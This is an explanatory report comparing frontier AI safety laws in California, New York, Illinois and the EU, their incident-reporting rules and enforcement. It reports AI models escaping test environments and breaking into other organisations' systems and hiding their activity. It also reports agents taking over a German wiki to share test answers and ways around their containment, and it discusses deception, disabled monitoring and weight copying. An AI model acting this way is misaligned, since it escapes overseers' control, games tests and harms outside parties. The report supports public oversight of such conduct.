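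But the law sets no minimum for what a company must promise in its framework. A company that commits to withholding any model that fails a test of biological risk breaks the law if it releases one. A company that promises only to consider the test result could probably release the same model legally. Companies therefore have a reason to make weaker or vaguer promises.

A company can also change its framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could drop a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, without breaking SB 53. British offshore operators need a regulator to accept their safety cases. The publication rule is still somewhat useful, because several AI companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why.

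### Is size a good measure of danger?

The 10²⁶ threshold is crude, like the 10,000-pound threshold for flammable liquids at chemical plants, but a company can usually work out before training whether its model will cross it. The threshold also exempts small firms, most of which could not build a model with the most dangerous abilities anyway.

But the threshold could miss some dangerous models. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one, which can transfer many of the larger model's abilities with far less computation. New York's original law covered some distilled models, but the state later removed that provision, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

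Revenue is an even less direct measure. A start-up could raise billions of dollars from investors and train one of the world's most capable models before it sold much. It would have to report incidents in California but would not need a safety framework. New York's original law instead used a company's spending on computation, and California's AB 1 would use spending on research and development, both of which would include such a start-up.

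California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future. By January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

All these laws put the main duties on the companies that train models. This at least avoids the badly aimed rules that Laufer and colleagues modeled, in which only the companies adapting models faced a minimum safety standard. But Cooley advises companies that substantially modify a frontier model to check whether they now count as frontier developers.

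### How the other laws differ

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement powers from August 2026 |
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ calculations | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ | General-purpose models, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ |
| Companies with the most duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same | Large frontier developers | Any company that offers a model above 10²⁵ in the EU |
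| Main documents | Safety framework; report on each new model | The same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | The same as New York, plus a yearly outside audit | Technical documentation, risk assessments and a public summary of training data |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | Without undue delay |
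| Power to stop a model | None based on its danger | Only if the company has not filed its statement | Relies on disclosure and audits | Officials can restrict, withdraw or recall it |

New York's RAISE Act was much stricter when Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it in December 2025. It barred large developers from releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it required a yearly outside audit. Hochul had signed on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the version she signed in March 2026 dropped both provisions. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that California's wording replaced much of the original text.

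New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that amended the act, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The statement identifies the company's owners, offices and contacts, so the bill bans unregistered companies rather than dangerous models. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the system. It can write further rules, including new reporting requirements, so New York could make its law stricter without a new vote in the legislature. California's emergency services office has no comparable power.

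Illinois requires the outside audits that New York had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, and it is the first in the country to require such audits of frontier developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. But the developer still hires the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system.

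### Europe's wider rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. All must publish a summary of their training data and have a policy on copyright. They must also keep technical documentation and give information to firms that build on their models, with exceptions for some open models.

Developers of models with "systemic risk" have stricter duties: they must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The example model with a trillion weights, trained with 6 × 10²⁵ calculations, would therefore face the strict European rules but not the three American laws.

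The Commission can also add a model below the threshold if its abilities are comparable to those of models above it, and a company can argue that its model should be exempt despite exceeding the threshold. This makes the European rules better suited to distilled models than a fixed number would be, but it leaves companies less certain which rules will apply and requires officials who can judge what a model can do.

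The laws differ most clearly in what officials can forbid. The Commission can order a company to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict a model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. California can sue a company for not following its own framework, but SB 53 doesn't let the state keep a model off the market on the grounds that the framework was too weak.

### National laws

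The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have barred companies from releasing advanced models that had not gone through a federal testing programme, but Congress has not passed it. The White House has instead urged Congress to override state AI laws, according to Cooley. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

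The states have also prepared for federal rules that add to their own. California and New York can let companies meet their incident-reporting duties by following equivalent federal rules. Illinois has a broader exemption, but Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that a federal standard would qualify only if it also matched the state's requirements for risk assessments and audits.

China regulates AI through separate measures, including 2023 rules for generative AI services offered to the public, rather than through a general law like the EU's.

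### How California narrowed its law

California's first attempt, SB 1047, was far more demanding. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in 2024. The bill would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model, be able to shut the model down, put reasonable safeguards in place, and undergo outside audits. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and created a state board to oversee them, according to the July 2025 analysis of SB 53 by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

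SB 1047 also defined safety incidents broadly. According to ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an event counted even if it hurt no one, as long as it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, for example because a model acted without a user's request or important controls failed.

The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that eight of California's members of Congress opposed the bill and called the concerns behind it "hypothetical". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on better evidence about where AI was heading. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that he also argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

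The second objection applies at least as strongly to SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, because that law also covers only the largest models and requires less of their developers. SB 53 answers the first objection better, because it is designed largely to produce evidence. But lawmakers then cut back the reports that would have supplied some of that evidence.

The table compares the July 2025 draft, including changes the committee proposed that month, with the law Newsom signed in September.

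| | July 2025 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of, or tampering with, model weights | Report every case | Report only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control of a model | Report if it causes death, injury or financial damage | Report only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test of such behaviour | Report every case | Report only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
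| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Who can change which companies are covered | The attorney general | The legislature |

Lawmakers narrowed the bill to address opposition, according to the same committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Business groups, including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the California Chamber of Commerce, had opposed it or demanded changes, while Anthropic supported it. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, also attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

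Lawmakers widened the definition of catastrophic risk by halving the number of casualties required, but they also narrowed it by removing harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", which left only single incidents. Some of the earlier, wider wording survives in the part of the law that protects employees. There, a theft of model weights that causes only property damage still counts as a critical safety incident, but the company does not have to report it.

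### The July 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had left test environments and entered other organisations' systems. The OpenAI models entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Meta disclosed a similar incident.

At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's emergency services office said the OpenAI case "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Three of the law's four categories clearly did not apply. Two require a death or bodily injury, and the other requires harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a disaster of the kind that kills dozens of people or destroys $1 billion of property.

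The remaining category, deception, is less clear. The law excludes tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. KQED reports that this expressly rules out the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing how good its models were at hacking. Outside investigators reported in late August, after the hearing, that the models had concealed some of their activity. The state could still decide that this did not show a "materially higher" catastrophic risk, and a company that wanted to avoid reporting could easily have argued over that wording.

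The July 2025 draft would probably have required a report. It covered a loss of control that caused financial damage, and investigating and repairing a break-in normally costs a company money. It also covered deception without requiring evidence that it raised catastrophic risk. The late amendments therefore seem to have removed the requirement to report.

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident too. That is plausible because important controls had failed. But OpenAI could have argued that a break-in at one company did not demonstrably increase the risk of a mass-casualty disaster.

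New York's shorter deadline would not have helped, because the state copied California's four categories. In Europe, the code of practice that helps companies comply with the AI Act sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. However, the Act generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it is less clear what a developer must report about an unreleased model, such as one of those in OpenAI's case.

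A duty to report might have changed little in this case, since OpenAI disclosed the incident itself and, according to KQED, told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement. The gap matters more for incidents that companies don't disclose, and nobody outside the companies knows how many of those there have been. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that linked OpenAI to an earlier undisclosed incident, in May, involving a German website.

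### What OpenAI asked for

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

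The request would fix much of the gap that became clear in July, but OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, as those involving conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. A model that sabotaged its own developer's safety research, or hid a copy of its weights on the developer's computers, might not qualify. Neither act would harm anyone outside the company at first, but both could be warnings of a more serious loss of control.

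OpenAI's support may also be partly self-interested. It had just suffered a public embarrassment, and a rule that binds every frontier developer would impose the same monitoring costs on its competitors. Self-interest is not a reason to reject the proposal. In the race models, too, firms can benefit from a rule that makes all of them more careful, and they will often support only that kind of rule.

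### Narrow or wide definitions?

Supporters of narrow definitions have good arguments. A rule written too early may address the wrong danger and be hard to remove. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A narrow law also costs small companies less and is easier to pass. SB 53 became law partly because Wiener accepted a narrow bill.

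Too many reports could also hide the important ones. California's emergency services office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every security breach an AI company might have. AI models constantly do unexpected things during testing, so a definition that covered all of them would be useless.

The main argument for wider definitions is that governments can learn from near misses. Suppose AI models escape their developers' control 20 times a year across the industry, and one escape in 200 kills or injures someone. If companies had to report only the escapes that cause death or injury, the state would receive one report every ten years on average. If they had to report every escape, it would receive 200 in the same period and could learn which safeguards fail before anyone dies. Even if an official needed five working days to study each report, this would take 100 days a year,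 less than half of one person's working time.

Offshore oil regulators collect reports of near misses for this reason. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and argues that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Wide reporting matters more for a law with that purpose than for one that mainly punishes harm.

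Wider reporting would not have to reveal companies' secrets or encourage copycats. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from public records requests, and from January 2027 the state will publish only anonymous summaries. If the state can keep the reports secure, the main drawback would therefore be the time officials and company staff spend on them.

The question of which incidents developers must report is also partly separate from the question of which companies the law covers. California could keep its 10²⁶ threshold, so that small firms stay exempt, and still require the largest developers to report more incidents. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local they did not regret it, and Khanna argued that regulation should be federal. But Congress would also have to decide which incidents a federal reporting rule should count.

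A better definition could depend on what a model did rather than how much harm followed. For example, the law could require developers to report whenever a model enters a system it had no permission to use, disables monitoring or copies its own weights. Developers can usually find this out within days, whereas the full damage from a break-in may take months to emerge. Officials would also not have to decide whether a near miss was almost a catastrophe.

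## Are AI safety rules being enforced?

By early December 2026, no government was known to have fined a developer under a law on frontier AI. These laws are new. California's took effect in January, and the European Commission could not impose fines until August. Rules on hiring software and driverless cars have longer enforcement records. New York City barely enforced its hiring law, while California took a company's driverless cars off the road three weeks after a serious accident.

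### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 deals with discrimination, but it shows what can happen when firms decide for themselves whether a law covers them. Since July 2023, employers in the city have needed a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias if they use certain software to help choose whom to hire or promote. They must also publish the results and tell applicants about the software.

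The audit compares how often the software selects people from each group. If it selects 30 percent of men and 24 percent of women, the ratio for women is 24 ÷ 30 = 0.8. American officials have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the law does not ban software with a lower ratio.

The law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence. An employer can conclude that the law doesn't apply because its recruiters treat the score as one factor among many, and it doesn't have to tell anyone.

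For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit report and 13 a notice to applicants. Outsiders could not tell whether the others were breaking the law, used no such software, or had decided that theirs was not covered. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had the most reason to conclude that the law did not apply to them.

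The city did little to check for violations. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the first two years of enforcement. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received two. Applicants seldom know that software has rejected them, and 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the right department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

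The fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. Each day counts as a separate violation, so a year of illegal use could cost almost $550,000. But an employer that expects nobody to check has little reason to worry about the fines.

### California's suspension of Cruise

California requires a permit for driverless cars, so its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can stop a company without first winning a lawsuit. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over.

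Cruise met the DMV the next day. The DMV said that Cruise showed it video only up to the first stop, and that the DMV learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed this. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later found that Cruise staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection but had not pointed out the dragging. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

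Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days later. Its chief executive resigned in November, and it dismissed about a quarter of its staff in December. A year later, General Motors stopped funding the taxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it.

Cruise also paid about $2.1 million in penalties to a state commission, NHTSA and the Justice Department over incomplete or false reports about the crash. Losing its permits clearly hurt the company far more, though General Motors also cited growing competition and the cost of expanding as reasons for the closure.

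Nobody has measured whether the suspension prevented injuries. Human drivers, who also cause accidents, presumably made many of the same trips. The case is better evidence that a regulator can act quickly when a company needs its permission to operate. It also shows how much the regulator depends on the company for information, even after a crash on a public street.

### The complaint against OpenAI under SB 53

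California has no comparable power to stop an AI model. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large frontier developers, but not from smaller ones, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025).

In February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project publicly accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developer, and that OpenAI lacked them.

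OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. It said it was confident it had complied with the law. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. The office does not appear to have brought a public case against any developer under SB 53 since then.

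The allegation is hard to judge because the rule OpenAI may have broken is an ambiguous sentence in its own policy. A court would have to decide what that sentence required.

### How large are the fines?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents and get access to models for testing. It can also fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The fines of up to 7 percent mentioned in some news reports apply to other parts of the AI Act, such as its bans on certain uses of AI. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

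Anthropic's revenue shows how different the two maximum fines are. It was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day, according to a securities filing. The European limit depends on revenue in the previous financial year, so the table gives one estimate based on 2025 and another based on 2026. The 2025 estimate assumes that revenue in every quarter equalled the third quarter's $1.4 billion. The 2026 estimate uses the growth rates in the filing and assumes that fourth-quarter revenue will match the third quarter's, for a total of about $50 billion.

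| Maximum fine for Anthropic | Amount | Time to earn it at the 2026 third-quarter rate |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| EU, fine imposed in 2026 | About $170 million | 22 hours |
| EU, fine imposed in 2027 | About $1.5 billion | 8 days |

Suppose a safety test would delay a new model by a week and cost Anthropic 1 percent of that week's revenue, or about $13 million. By the expected-penalty formula, a $1 million fine would not make the test financially worthwhile even if the company were certain to be caught. California could fine the company for several violations, but it would need to prove at least 13 to match the cost of the delay. The expected European fine could match that cost even if the chance of punishment were only 10 percent.

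Actual fines could be much smaller than these maximums. But judging by the effect of OSHA's press releases, a public finding that a developer broke its safety promises might matter more than the $1 million fine.

### Does Europe have enough staff?

Published staff numbers for the AI Office conflict, mostly because they count different groups. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes the clearest breakdown, which a Commission official gave in late July. The office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had earlier told the European Parliament that the AI safety unit had more than 40 staff, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI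 enforcement powers on Sunday* reports 36 staff in the unit that evaluates advanced models. The figures of 38, more than 40 and 36 probably describe the same team at slightly different times.

McNeil (2026) also reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. But Soares found that the Commission had only proposed these posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

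The think tank Pour Demain considers the planned staffing inadequate and recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That would make better use of a small team. METR spent about 28 person-weeks on its study of Anthropic, so 38 people doing nothing else could carry out about 60 studies of that size a year.

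Getting access from the companies may be a bigger obstacle. Before August, EU officials relied on companies to grant it voluntarily. OpenAI offered access, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to a similar offer, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission can now compel access, but it still needs people who can interpret what they find.

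### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. This date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers. It is consistent with *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Euractiv's interview with Virkkunen, which was published two days later. Some accounts seem to date the requests to September because other outlets, including Boursorama, covered them on 1 September.

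The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic may have come later. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates them to October. In August, Virkkunen said that some developers had not received safety questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had first handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office found these insufficient. These accounts are consistent with a second round of requests in the autumn, but the Commission has not published a full list of recipients and dates.

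The Commission sent safety questions only to some developers of the most advanced models. News reports also mention requests to more than 30 companies, but according to Euractiv those were about copyright. The safety questions covered how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Virkkunen later said the Commission also wanted to know whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request and then impose a fine.

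The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic had not legally become investigations, although Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described them that way. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers, according to Stanciuc.

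The Commission has gone four months without opening a formal case. That doesn't prove enforcement is weak, since the Commission has to gather evidence that will stand up in court. But it faces political pressure to go slowly. After it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to retaliate. Touzet argues that the first three to six months are likely to shape enforcement for years.

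### OpenAI's report on a German wiki

The Commission has also received a report from OpenAI about an incident that began in the spring of 2026. OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) took over DSEwiki, a dormant German-language site for programmers, and left about 18,000 messages there over two months. They used the site to share answers to test questions and ways around the restrictions meant to contain them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site*.

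OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, after outside researchers discovered it, and the Commission confirmed soon afterward that it had received a report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the Commission would not say when it received the report. The date matters because the AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and Reuters found that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks before the company said anything publicly. If the duty applied at all, a confidential report soon after they found out might have been on time, but a first report in September would be much harder to defend.

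That is uncertain, because the incident does not fit the deadlines in the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed. The code sets a deadline of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to people, property or the environment. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown that they caused measurable harm.

Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that Commission officials also said OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the July break-ins before announcing them. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Both accounts could be true if the companies informed the Commission but not the Parliament.

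### Does the AI Act cover models that are still being tested?

Any case against OpenAI or Anthropic will probably depend on whether a research exemption applies. Article 2(8) of the AI Act, quoted by Apollo Research, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a model reaches the market or enters service. Recital 25, which explains the purpose of the exemption, extends it to testing that companies do to develop a product. Lawyers told Euronews that the July incidents fell outside the law because they happened during tests. OpenAI also says that the model mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face was an internal research model that it never released.

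But Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that the second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe. The exemption covers only activity before release, so it doesn't seem to protect later tests of a model already on the market. This looks like the Commission's best argument, at least for that model.

People familiar with the Commission's plans gave Bloomberg another argument, that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research. This argument would apply to unreleased models too, but it seems harder to reconcile with the exemption. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the models did enter real systems. However, the Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside a laboratory, which does not describe an accidental escape very well.

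A company may also put a model into service under the Act when its own staff start using it. Apollo Research argues that the Act generally applies to internal use, but acknowledges some uncertainty about general-purpose models. This matters because AI companies use their most capable models internally before they sell them.

A research exemption makes sense when an experiment can only affect the people running it, but much less sense when a model can break into another company's computers before it is released. If the courts interpret the exemption broadly, the Commission will need a change in the law to cover such cases, just as California would.

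### Have the laws reduced incidents?

No study has yet linked any frontier AI law to fewer incidents. The laws are too new, and most of the evidence is confidential. A control group will also be hard to find, because the same few companies train nearly all the covered models and sell them worldwide. A developer that becomes more careful because of European rules will probably also be more careful in places without such rules.

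Incident counts could also mislead, for the same reason injury counts can. A rise in the numbers in California's yearly summaries may mean only that companies have become better at noticing and reporting problems.

Officials could learn more quickly by recording who discovered each incident, how long it had been going on and how soon the developer reported it. Outside researchers found the takeover of the German wiki after two months, and Hugging Face detected the July break-in independently. If developers start to catch such incidents themselves within hours, that would be early evidence that their monitoring has improved, but it would not show that a law caused the improvement.
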